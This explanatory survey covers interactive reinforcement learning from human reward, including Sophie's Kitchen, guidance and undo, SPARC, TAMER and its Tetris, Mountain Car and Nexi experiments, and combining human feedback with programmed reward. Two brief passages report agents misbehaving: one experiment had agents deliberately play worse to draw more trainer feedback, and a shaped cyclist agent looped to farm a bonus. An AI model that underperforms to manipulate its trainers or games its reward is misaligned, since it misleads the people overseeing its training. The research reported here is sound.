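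Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie has to mix the flour and eggs in the bowl, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper, lists one way to do this in 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters and send everything back to the start. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, put the number of possible states at about 10,000, with two to seven actions available in each.

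Sophie learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The player drags the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, and can send any value between −1 and 1. The game also has a programmed reward, which is −1 for a disaster, −0.04 for other steps short of the goal, and positive for a finished cake. If the cake earns a reward of 1, its discounted value at the first of those 28 actions is only about 0.0004, so early on nearly all the useful information has to come from the player.

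Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. The instructions compared this to telling Sophie, "this is what I'm talking about". The researchers wanted to know whether people would rather comment on particular objects than on the whole situation. The algorithm ignored which object the player had clicked and treated the reward like any other.

### Rewards for actions Sophie had not taken yet

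In the first study, 18 people from the MIT campus played the game. On average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7. The instructions said that they could not tell Sophie what to do and could only give feedback. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and then an experimenter tested how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone. Part of their pay depended on the result. Thomaz and colleagues report that only one person failed to teach the task, but a software error interrupted four other sessions, and only 13 people finished the whole task.

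If players had used object rewards purely as feedback, they would have rewarded the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of their object rewards went to that object. The researchers also looked at rewards given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. No sensible way of baking the cake involves putting either one back there empty, so a player who rewarded it must have wanted Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards like this. In interviews, many players said they had been trying to show Sophie which object to use next.

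A Q-learner can't interpret such a reward correctly. Suppose Sophie puts the eggs back on the shelf without using them, and the player then gives the bowl a reward of 1 to mean "take this next". The algorithm credits the reward to putting the eggs back, so the value of that action rises by 0.3.

This is good evidence that people want to steer a learner as well as judge it. It is weaker evidence of how often they would try to steer with only approval and disapproval keys, because clicking on an object gave them an obvious way to point at things.

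### How players adapted to the learner

Players gave feedback at a rising rate over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected the rate to fall, as it had with Cobot's users. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and many said they gave more once they realised their rewards were helping. The difference from Cobot isn't very surprising, since these players were paid and spent about half an hour training Sophie, while Cobot's users had months to lose interest.

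Several players said Sophie learned in stages, with long periods of apparently random behaviour followed by sudden improvement. This is a fair description of Q-learning, because a reward changes what Sophie does only when the same state comes up again, which often means waiting until the next attempt. A Q-learner benefits most from rewards early in training, but players gave more of them later.

Players also found out, without being told, that object rewards had no special effect. Many tried them in the first quarter of training but had stopped by the last quarter, explaining that the rewards "did not seem to be working". So the rewards players gave depended partly on what they currently believed about the learner, which violates the assumption of steady rewards in Q-learning's convergence proof.

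### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving players a second signal. Players could now right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it and direct Sophie's attention to it. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player had marked an object, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving it, and otherwise chose as before. Rewards still changed the action values, but players could no longer attach them to objects.

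Thomaz first trained ten agents with guidance and ten without, following a strict routine on a slightly shorter version of the task. She then recruited additional people to play the full game with guidance and compared them with a group that could only give rewards. The statistical test she reports implies 28 people in all. The averages were:

| | Thomaz, reward only | Thomaz, with guidance | Volunteers, reward only | Volunteers, with guidance |
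|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the cake | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 152 | 93 | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 44 | 26 | 124 | 63 |

For the volunteers, guidance roughly halved the number of attempts and cut failures by 38%. With guidance, Sophie spent 72% of the time in states on or near an efficient route to the cake, compared with 60% without it. Thomaz's own runs showed the same pattern, so these large effects are unlikely to have come only from differences between the two groups of volunteers.

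However, guidance is a much stronger signal than the name suggests. When Sophie faces the shelf with empty hands, the only action involving the bowl is to pick it up, so marking the bowl amounts to a command. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach faster when allowed to tell the agent what to do. Suay and Chernova found the same benefit when they trained a sorting robot a few years later.

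### Letting the player see what Sophie is considering

A player who can't tell when Sophie needs help may give guidance at the wrong time. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore made Sophie look at objects before acting. If several actions had nearly equal values, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each. A long series of looks meant Sophie had no clear preference, while a single look showed what Sophie would do next.

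They tested this online with a shorter task that had no bowl or spoon. Players mixed the ingredients in the tray, and Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from. The comparison, which covered about 53 people, was between guidance alone and guidance with gaze. When Sophie had three or more equally good options, the share of guidance that players gave rose from 36% to 48% with gaze. When there were three or fewer, it fell from 85% to 79%. (Cases with exactly three options count in both groups, so the figures add up to more than 100%.)

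With gaze, players gave more of their guidance when Sophie was uncertain, but they also had more time to give it. The pause before each action was a fixed length without gaze, whereas four equally good objects gave the player four seconds to respond when gaze was on. Some of the shift may have come from this extra time rather than from a better understanding of Sophie. The results also cover only the timing of guidance and don't show that Sophie learned faster.

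Thomaz found a clearer benefit with Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face and movable ears. People taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. The robot sometimes misheard a word or missed a pointing gesture. When its gaze and gestures showed whether it had understood, people finished more efficiently and dealt better with errors than when it communicated only through the task.

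### What disapproval asks for

Players also gave more praise than disapproval, with about 70% of their rewards being positive. Most favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and Breazeal suggested that people might be trying to encourage Sophie. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of their 2008 journal article, the researchers later let players send a reward directly to Sophie rather than to the general situation, and the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out.

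They also suggested that people gave up on disapproval because it seemed to have no effect. If Sophie picks up the eggs and turns to the oven, and the player sends a strong negative reward, the algorithm lowers the value of turning to the oven while holding eggs. But that only matters the next time Sophie is in the same position. Sophie is still standing at the oven with the eggs and may put them in.

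Thomaz argues that praise simply means that the last action was good, while disapproval means both that it was bad and that the agent should now do something about it. In a new version of the game, any reward below −0.25 therefore lowered the last action's value and made Sophie reverse the action if possible. Sophie would turn back from the oven or put down whatever it had just picked up, but it could not undo using one object on another.

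Ninety-seven people played the shortened online game, either with or without this undo response. With undo, the average number of failures fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and the number of actions before the first finished cake fell from 209 to 165. Total actions in training fell only from 256 to 224, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Undo seems to have prevented accidents more than it sped up learning. This is expected because turning away from the oven saves the eggs whether or not Sophie has learned anything. Preventing accidents is still valuable, especially for a physical robot, which might not survive many failures.

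Going back isn't always the right response to negative feedback, though. When Leonardo demonstrated a task and a person said "not quite", the robot stayed where it was and waited for instructions on how to finish. Waiting makes sense if the work so far is incomplete, and undoing does if the agent has gone the wrong way, but the agent can't tell from the negative signal alone which the person means.

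### Taking full control in the same kitchen

Guidance and undo both gave players more control over Sophie's next action. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) gave the teacher full control in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a method called SPARC. Sophie looks at the object or location involved in her next planned action and waits two seconds. The teacher can click on something else to order a different action, or do nothing and let the plan go ahead. An action the teacher orders earns a reward of 0.5, and one the teacher allows earns 0.25. Silence therefore counts as approval, whereas Suay's sorting robot recorded it as a reward of zero.

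The researchers compared SPARC with their own version of Thomaz and Breazeal's learner, which included guidance, gaze and undo. Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, trained Sophie three times with each method. Half started with SPARC and half with the older method. Each session lasted up to 25 minutes and ended with a single test, scored by how many of six main steps Sophie completed.

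People reached higher scores with SPARC than with the older method, whichever they used first, and had fewer failures along the way. Only 12.5% managed to teach the whole task with the older method. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the older method. People also found SPARC less demanding, and 38 of the 40 preferred it. About half of all participants mentioned being able to control or instruct the robot as a reason. Ten people considered the older method more natural, and one explained that "people learn from their mistakes faster".

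Surprisingly few people succeeded, given that nearly everyone in the original study had. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants had less experience with machine learning and often failed to reward correct actions consistently. But the learner was also different. They couldn't get the original code, so they rebuilt the game from published descriptions, and their update rule didn't pass reward back from later steps to earlier ones. They chose this rule so that everything Sophie learned would come from the teacher, and they acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would have performed better.

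This change probably hurt the older method far more than SPARC. With ordinary Q-learning, a player who praises Sophie for mixing the batter also gradually raises the value of fetching the flour. In the rebuilt version, the player has to praise every step separately, including fetching the flour. SPARC rewards each step automatically, so its users couldn't forget to do so. One of the researchers, following an ideal strategy, trained Sophie successfully in all five attempts with each method, but it took 4.5 minutes with the older one and 36 seconds with SPARC. The older method could work even in this form, but it required a very consistent teacher.

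SPARC's advantages in speed and safety are more convincing, because they follow from how it works. The teacher sees each action coming and can replace it, so Sophie doesn't have to put the spoon in the oven to learn that this is wrong. The researcher averaged 3.2 failures per session with the older method and none with SPARC. But the teacher has to watch constantly, because a mistake goes ahead and earns a reward if the teacher looks away for two seconds. Some people let Sophie get stuck turning left and right.

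### How far the results reach beyond one kitchen

All the players had a recipe, so they could work out the correct next action at any point. This favours guidance and SPARC, which depend on the teacher knowing what to do. Sophie's Kitchen does not include tasks that people can judge but not perform, where a teacher using SPARC might have no useful command to give.

The kitchen was also unusually forgiving. Each action always had the same effect, the game waited for the player before each guided action, and Sophie could put down anything it picked up, whereas a real robot can't undo spilling flour. The size of the benefits probably depends on such details, since even the two versions of the game gave very different results. With rewards alone, players had about 19 failures in the full kitchen and 7 in the online one.

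The finding that people reward future actions depends less on these details. It contradicts a general assumption about what human reward means, and 15 players were enough to show that the assumption can fail. But one game, played mostly by volunteers from around a university, can't show how often it fails elsewhere.

Later researchers applied the finding to a physical robot. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a learner for Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, that accepts feedback on what the robot is about to do as well as on what it has done. A trainer can therefore teach the robot to avoid an accident before it ever happens by objecting to the planned action.

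## How does TAMER learn from a trainer's button presses?

Sophie and Suay's sorting robot both learned by Q-learning, which treats a trainer's signal as reward to collect over time. In TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin instead treat a button press as a label on something the agent has just done. The agent learns to predict which label each possible action would get, then takes the action with the best predicted label. Knox and Stone introduced the method in *TAMER* (2008) with the Tetris experiment described at the start, and most later researchers working on live human reward have either built on it or disputed it.

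### Why a press can serve as a label

In checkers, a programmed reward usually comes only at the end of the game. A person watching can spot a blunder immediately, even if it hasn't lost any pieces yet. She already considers a move's later consequences when she judges it, so Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to add up future reward as well.

Her disapproval also comes within the time it takes her to judge the move and press a key, so it can refer to only a few recent actions. If the agent can identify the one she meant, it has a labelled example that pairs the state and action with her signal. Learning to predict labels from such examples is *supervised learning*, which is generally much easier than learning from delayed reward.

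Formally, Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has a function H(s, a), which gives the signal she would send for action a in state s. The agent learns an estimate of it, written Ĥ, and chooses the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a). This is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. If the agent stores its predictions in a table, the Q-learning update shrinks to

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)],

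where h is the trainer's signal.

In the grid of 30 squares, a Q-learner rewarded only at the goal needed 19 runs before its first move gained any value. With TAMER and the same step size of 0.5, one press of the approval key after the first move raises its value to 0.5 immediately. The drawback is that the trainer has to teach the correct move in every part of the grid and can't simply reward the robot for reaching the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge this trade-off. They write that far-sighted learners are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. (Knox and Stone (2015) describe VI-TAMER, the first far-sighted algorithm to learn successfully from human reward.)

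The argument depends on the trainer correctly judging what will follow an action. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) compares her signal to a noisy estimate of the total future reward, given how she expects the agent to behave after the action. Suppose she praises the car in Mountain Car for rolling backwards up the left-hand hill, because it will need the momentum. Her praise is a correct label only if the car then accelerates to the right, which it may not do early in training. She may also have misunderstood the task.

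### The algorithm, line by line

The basic version of TAMER repeats the following loop, once for each action:

1. Add up the trainer's presses since the last action to get h.
2. If h is 0, skip the next step.
3. Subtract the model's prediction for the last action from h, and adjust the model to reduce this error.
4. Observe the new state and predict the signal for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction, and store its description for the next update.

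A Tetris board of 10 by 20 squares has more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, too many for a table to be useful, so Knox and Stone described the board with 22 numbers, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). The agent chooses where each piece should end up, and the model's inputs are the changes that choice makes to the 22 numbers. The model predicts the trainer's signal as a weighted sum of those changes.

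A simplified example uses two of those numbers, the holes and the height of the tallest column, with made-up weights of −0.2 and −0.1. A placement that adds two holes and raises the tallest column by one has a predicted signal of −0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.5. The trainer dislikes it and presses the disapproval key twice, so h is −2 and the error is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for holes changes by 0.01 × (−1.5) × 2 = −0.03, to −0.23, and the weight for height changes to −0.115.

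Suppose that one placement of the next piece would add a hole and another would raise the tallest column by one. Their predicted rewards are −0.23 and −0.115, so the agent chooses the second. The trainer has never given feedback on this board, but her earlier presses changed how the agent ranks placements on every board. This is probably a large part of why a few hundred presses are enough.

With such small steps, the predictions may never get close to the signals the trainer gives. Knox and Stone point out that this doesn't matter as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in the same order as H.

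Silence is hard to interpret, so TAMER skips the update when the trainer's reward, h, is 0. Otherwise, silence could erase earlier praise, as it did with Suay's robot. Later versions changed this rule. Some also gave the trainer a switch for turning learning on and off, so the agent could tell a silent trainer from an absent one.

Reinforcement learners normally have to try other actions to find out whether they are better, but a TAMER agent can always choose the action with the highest prediction because its trainer can push it to try others. If the robot in the grid keeps walking into a wall, the trainer can press the disapproval key until the prediction for that move falls below another, and then the robot tries something else. This works only if the trainer knows that there is something better to try. Knox and Stone say that an agent needs another way to explore if its trainer doesn't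 know about some good actions.

It also matters that the model labels actions. When the researchers tried to predict the signal from the state alone, the agent learned nothing noticeable. Knox and colleagues explain in their 2009 design principles that the trainer would then have to rank all the states correctly, which is extremely difficult even in a small task. When the model labels actions, she only has to make the best action rank highest in each state.

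Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards over time, which is partly why they chose a model that changes a little after every signal. Recent presses therefore count for more than old ones. This lets a trainer change her mind, but a TAMER agent can also forget what she taught it earlier.

TAMER is easy to build from existing software. Knox and Stone's website for their 2009 experiments gives instructions for converting Sarsa into TAMER. Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. To convert it, the programmer sets the discount factor to 0, turns off random exploration, replaces the programmed reward with the trainer's signal, and skips updates when the trainer gives no signal. The programmer also removes the mechanism that passes reward back to earlier actions and considers using a smaller step size.

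### Working out which action the trainer meant

In a task as fast as Mountain Car, a trainer's button press may come several actions late, so Knox and Stone estimate the probability that the trainer was responding to each recent action.

They assume that each signal refers to exactly one action. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the signal for it. If an action started tᵢ seconds before the signal and the next one started tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the probability that the trainer meant the earlier action is

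cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

This probability is the action's *credit*. For the newest action, the integral starts at 0, the moment of the signal. The credits add up to 1, because the trainer must have meant one of the actions.

In Mountain Car, the researchers assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is therefore 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 inside that range and 0 outside it. Actions last 0.15 seconds, so if a press comes at the end of one, the last four get the following credit:

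| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The 2009 algorithm then multiplies the description of each action by its credit, adds the results and treats the sum as a single labelled example. Suppose each of these four actions has its own weight, all weights start at 0, and the trainer presses the approval key once. The prediction for the sum is 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights rise by 0, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.0375.

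At least 62.5% of the credit goes to actions other than the one the trainer meant. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm. For most of a run they are probably right, because a car that is accelerating left is usually still doing so 0.15 seconds later, in almost the same place. Splitting the credit is most misleading when the car changes direction, but the timing of those changes separates a fast run from a slow one, and the researchers told trainers to pay particular attention to it.

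The choice of density is also a guess about how quickly trainers react. In their design principles, Knox and colleagues preferred a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then falls slowly, because it resembles measured reaction times in visual search. It gives some credit to older actions in case the trainer was slow. If a trainer takes a full second to respond, the flat density used in Mountain Car assigns her feedback only to actions she did not mean to judge. Knox and colleagues suggested measuring each trainer's reaction times and fitting the curve to them.

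### The 2009 experiments

Knox and Stone compared the nine trainers' Tetris agents with published results for programs that learned from the score alone. Those programs used various methods, including a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many candidate players.

| Method | Lines per game by game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
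| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER reached a decent level much faster than the other methods, but it scored by far the lowest of the four that got beyond 50 lines per game. Knox and Stone's own Sarsa agent cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

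The gap in speed is a little less impressive than the table suggests. An earlier version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth. The human trainers had also practised on two earlier agents. Leaving out this practice seems fair if the aim is to limit the number of games an agent plays, but it still takes up the trainer's time.

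Mountain Car allowed a better-controlled comparison because Knox and Stone could run the other learner themselves. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and the first agent was practice. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa, which used the same kind of model but received a programmed reward of −1 for every step it took to reach the goal. They tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over its first 3 episodes and another over its first 20.

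On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, then about matched it. They took fewer total steps than either Sarsa agent. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode one. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen, so technical knowledge didn't seem to help.

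This is good evidence for TAMER's speed, since the Sarsa agents had been through at least fifty rounds of tuning. It is much weaker evidence that people naturally give feedback in the way TAMER requires. Knox and Stone told the Mountain Car trainers to respond very shortly after an action, to be consistent, and not to reward anything they expected but had not yet seen. Most players in Sophie's Kitchen had rewarded expected actions without being asked to. The trainers had also driven the car until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like, so they were unusually well prepared to judge one.

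### How much feedback trainers give

A TAMER agent stops learning when its trainer stops pressing keys, so several later studies tried to keep trainers engaged. A 2012 study by Knox and colleagues first tested whether people give better feedback if they don't know they are teaching. Some of the researchers suspected that trainers would lose interest once the agent looked competent, and that designers might have to deceive them to get enough feedback.

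In one experiment, 27 students trained a Tetris agent in the usual way. Another 30 believed they were criticising a recording, although their agents were learning too. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents cleared a similar number of lines. For each measure, a statistical comparison found that no difference was more than four times as likely as a difference. Someone who thinks she is watching a recording has no reason to encourage the agent or steer its next move, so the result fits the idea that a key press is mainly a judgement. But the two groups could have used the keys differently in ways these measures would miss.

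The second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by playing badly. In one group of 30, the agent was more likely to pick moves it rated poorly whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. In another group of 30, each agent picked such moves on a schedule copied from an agent in the first group, regardless of what its own trainer did. A third group of 19 had ordinary TAMER agents.

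Across all trainers, the deliberate mistakes made no significant difference to how often people gave feedback, and they led to significantly worse agents. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, because a deliberate mistake hardly stands out in an agent that always plays badly. Among these, the agents that responded to their trainers got the most feedback, but only ten trainers remained in that group, and its lead over the ordinary agents was only marginally significant. The experiment only weakly supports the plausible idea that misbehaving attracts attention, and the extra feedback didn't produce better players.

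The experiment's averages also hide a wide split between agents. Towards the end of training, 23 of the 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and the other nine fell in between. The deliberate mistakes probably account for much of the failure, since 16 of the 19 trainers with ordinary agents passed the ten-line test.

In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues tried showing trainers more information instead, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. They put a Tetris agent online and let people train it as often as they liked for a week. One group saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game. Another saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the board was unlike any the trainer had given feedback on. A control group saw neither chart. The study kept data from 51 people.

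| Chart shown | Trainers | Extra feedback compared with control | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to train longer and give much more feedback, but the agents whose trainers gave the most feedback ended up with the lowest average score. Li and colleagues explain this with a saying from management, "you get what you measure". Any key press on an unfamiliar board lowered the uncertainty bar, whether or not the judgement was sound. Trainers who saw this bar gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with a tall stack in the middle, where feedback probably did little to help the agent learn good play.

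The explanation makes sense, but the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the charts may not have affected the quality of play. The evidence for the increase in feedback is much stronger.

Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) found a similar pattern in a far larger study, in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, trained an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the well-known platform game. Some trainers could see how their agent ranked against those of the friends or relatives training alongside them. Seeing the rankings led these trainers to give slightly more feedback. Their agents also scored somewhat higher, but even with this many people the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study does show that TAMER works outside a laboratory, with trainers aged 6 to 72.

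### Five behaviours for a physical robot

Tetris and Mountain Car each have an obvious score, but live human reward is most useful for behaviour that nobody has written a score for. Knox, Stone and Breazeal tested this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013) with Nexi, the wheeled humanoid robot.

The robot Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It sensed the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move around the room. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Other buttons turned learning off or stopped the robot in an emergency.

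To predict the signal for an action, Nexi averaged the labels from the most similar situations in which it had tried that action. The researchers shrank each label further towards zero the more its situation differed from the current one. Otherwise, one early punishment for turning left could have stopped Nexi from turning left anywhere.

Knox trained all five behaviours himself, changing only the feedback and the way he moved the object:

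| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Minutes of active training |
|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 |

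Several other training sessions failed, nearly always because Knox and Nexi's software had different information. Most often, the object moved out of range of the motion-capture cameras, and Nexi kept acting on the object's last known position while Knox judged Nexi's behaviour by where the object really was. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and Knox taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions.

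Nexi also took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action. The researchers assumed that feedback came between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the action it referred to. If Knox pressed a button 0.5 seconds after Nexi switched from turning to driving forward, each action got half the credit. But Nexi might barely have started driving by then, so Knox could have been judging only the turn. To reduce such errors, the researchers made every action last at least 1.5 seconds.

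Suay and Chernova had already trained a robot with human reward alone, but their trainer followed fixed rules about when to give reward. Knox gave feedback freely, and the variety of behaviours convincingly demonstrates TAMER's flexibility. However, the study had only one trainer, who had invented the algorithm. Knox also had more practice and a better training strategy when teaching the four behaviours that the robot learned quickly, so the times in the table don't show which behaviours are harder to teach.

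### Where performance levels off

Knox and Stone expected a TAMER agent's performance to be limited by what its trainer could convey. In 2008, though, they attributed the 66-line result in Tetris mostly to the model. They suspected that a weighted sum of 22 numbers was too simple to capture a trainer's judgements, and that small updates of a fixed size limited its learning. The trainers may also have limited the result, since most soon stopped trying to improve on it.

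The later online study supports them. Its control group used the same basic method with 46 numbers to describe the board, and their agents finished with an average of 926.5 lines per game, which shows that people could teach agents to clear more than 66 lines. The trainers also had up to a week, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the better description and how much from the extra time.

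Even with a better model, the agent is limited by the trainer's judgment. A reasonably good Tetris player can see that a placement leaves a hole, but she probably can't tell which of two tidy placements is better for a program that might go on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines. If she approves both equally, the agent has no other way to find out, because it never sees the score. It also won't experiment once she is satisfied, because it always takes the action for which it predicts the most reward from her.

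A learner with a programmed reward can keep improving after the people watching it have no more useful feedback to give. Knox and Stone therefore proposed combining the trainer's feedback with a programmed reward where one exists, relying mostly on the trainer at first and on the programmed reward for fine-tuning.

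## How can human feedback be combined with a programmed reward?

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tried to combine the fast early learning of a TAMER agent with the higher final performance of an agent that learns from a programmed reward.

They thought the two signals had opposite strengths. The programmed reward in Mountain Car is the same whether or not the car is rolling the right way, so it gives very little information about any single action. But it can't be wrong, because it defines good performance. A trainer's feedback is far more informative, but she makes errors, gets bored and may have low standards.

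In TAMER+RL, which combines human feedback with a programmed reward, the reward alone determines which policy is best, and the feedback only helps the agent find it. The trainer no longer decides which behavior is best, as she did under TAMER, so the method suits tasks that already have a trustworthy programmed reward. In the first version, the trainer trains a TAMER agent and then leaves. A standard reinforcement learner takes over, guided by Ĥ, the finished model of her feedback.

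### Eight ways to use the trainer's model

Knox and Stone tested eight ways of adding the human model, Ĥ, to the standard learner, Sarsa(λ), a form of Sarsa that also passes each correction back to recent actions. In the table, R is the programmed reward and β is the weight on Ĥ.

| What Ĥ changes | Method | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| The reward | State potential | R′ = R + β × (change in φ since the last step), where φ(s) is the largest Ĥ(s, a) in state s |
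| The action values | Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), both for choosing actions and for updating Q |
| The action values | Starting values | Train Q to match βĤ before practice begins |
| The action values | Extra feature | Give the model of Q the prediction Ĥ(s, a) as another input |
| The action values | Extra action | Add the action "do what the TAMER agent would do" |
| Only the choice | Action biasing | Choose the action with the largest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
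| Only the choice | Control sharing | With probability β, choose the action with the largest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose as usual |

Reward shaping, the most obvious of these methods, adds a prediction of the human's reward to the programmed reward. The learner in Sophie's Kitchen did nearly the same, but added the player's actual reward. Q augmentation resembles the keepaway players' advice unit, which added a fixed bonus to their learned estimates. Action biasing uses the same sum as Q augmentation but leaves Ĥ out when it updates Q.

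For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, Knox and Stone cut the weight on human feedback by 2% after every episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes. The trainer's influence was therefore strongest at the start, when the agent had learned the least.

### When extra reward changes the best policy

Adding anything to a reward can change which policy earns the most. For example, the earlier bonus gave a robot 0.1 for every move towards the goal in the grid of 30 squares. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight from the start to the goal is worth about 2.6. Stepping forward and back forever is worth about 5.0, so a good learner would never reach the goal.

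Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recount a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus meant to draw it towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The programmer first gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which works like height on a map. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

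F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the grid, Φ could be −0.1 times the number of moves left to the goal. A step forward then earns roughly 0.1, and a step back loses roughly as much. Over n moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because all the terms in between cancel. The goal has a potential of 0 and the start has a potential of −1.9, so a robot that walks to the goal collects 1.9 in bonuses. For a robot that wanders forever, γⁿ shrinks to 0, so it also collects 1.9. The bonus adds the same amount to every policy and can't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states may change the best policy, unless the programmer knows something more about the task.

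Predicted human reward generally doesn't have this form. A trainer who praises a robot for approaching the goal may not take back the same amount when it retreats. Knox and Stone faded the bonus to zero, which eventually restores the original reward, but until then the bonus can still change which policy is optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that even a potential-based bonus loses its guarantee if a designer multiplies the whole bonus by a shrinking weight. The weight has to go inside the potential, as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the current weight and w′ is the next one.

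### A worked example at a junction

Suppose the robot is at a junction in another grid, with a short route of four moves to the goal and a long route of six. The programmed reward is −1 per move and the discount factor is 1, so the correct action values are −4 and −6. The trainer has mistakenly taught the robot to prefer the long route, so Ĥ is 1 for every move along the long route and 0 for every move along the short one. β is 3.

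With action biasing, the long route scores −6 + 3 = −3 and the short route scores −4 + 0 = −4, so the robot takes the long one. But the updates use only the programmed reward, so the learned values stay at −6 and −4. If the designer sets β to 0, the robot takes the short route on its next run.

With reward shaping, each move on the long route earns −1 + 3 = 2, so the learned value of taking it rises to 12. The value of the short route remains −4. Setting β to 0 restores the correct reward but leaves the 12 in the table. A Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 then has to take the long route 67 more times before the route's learned value falls below −4. The error also spreads to earlier moves. A move that leads into the junction has a learned value of 11 instead of the correct −5, so the robot may take a detour to reach the junction.

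A gradual fade would give these values time to adjust, but the robot would still have to unlearn them by experience. The size of the error also depends on the route's length. Action biasing counts the predicted praise for one move, while reward shaping counts it for all six moves.

### Training first, then practice

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone used Mountain Car and two models that people had already trained with TAMER. One was about average among the models from 19 trainers, and the other was the best. Each combined agent practised for 500 episodes per run, over at least 30 runs. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa(λ) alone and with a TAMER agent that followed Ĥ and learned nothing further.

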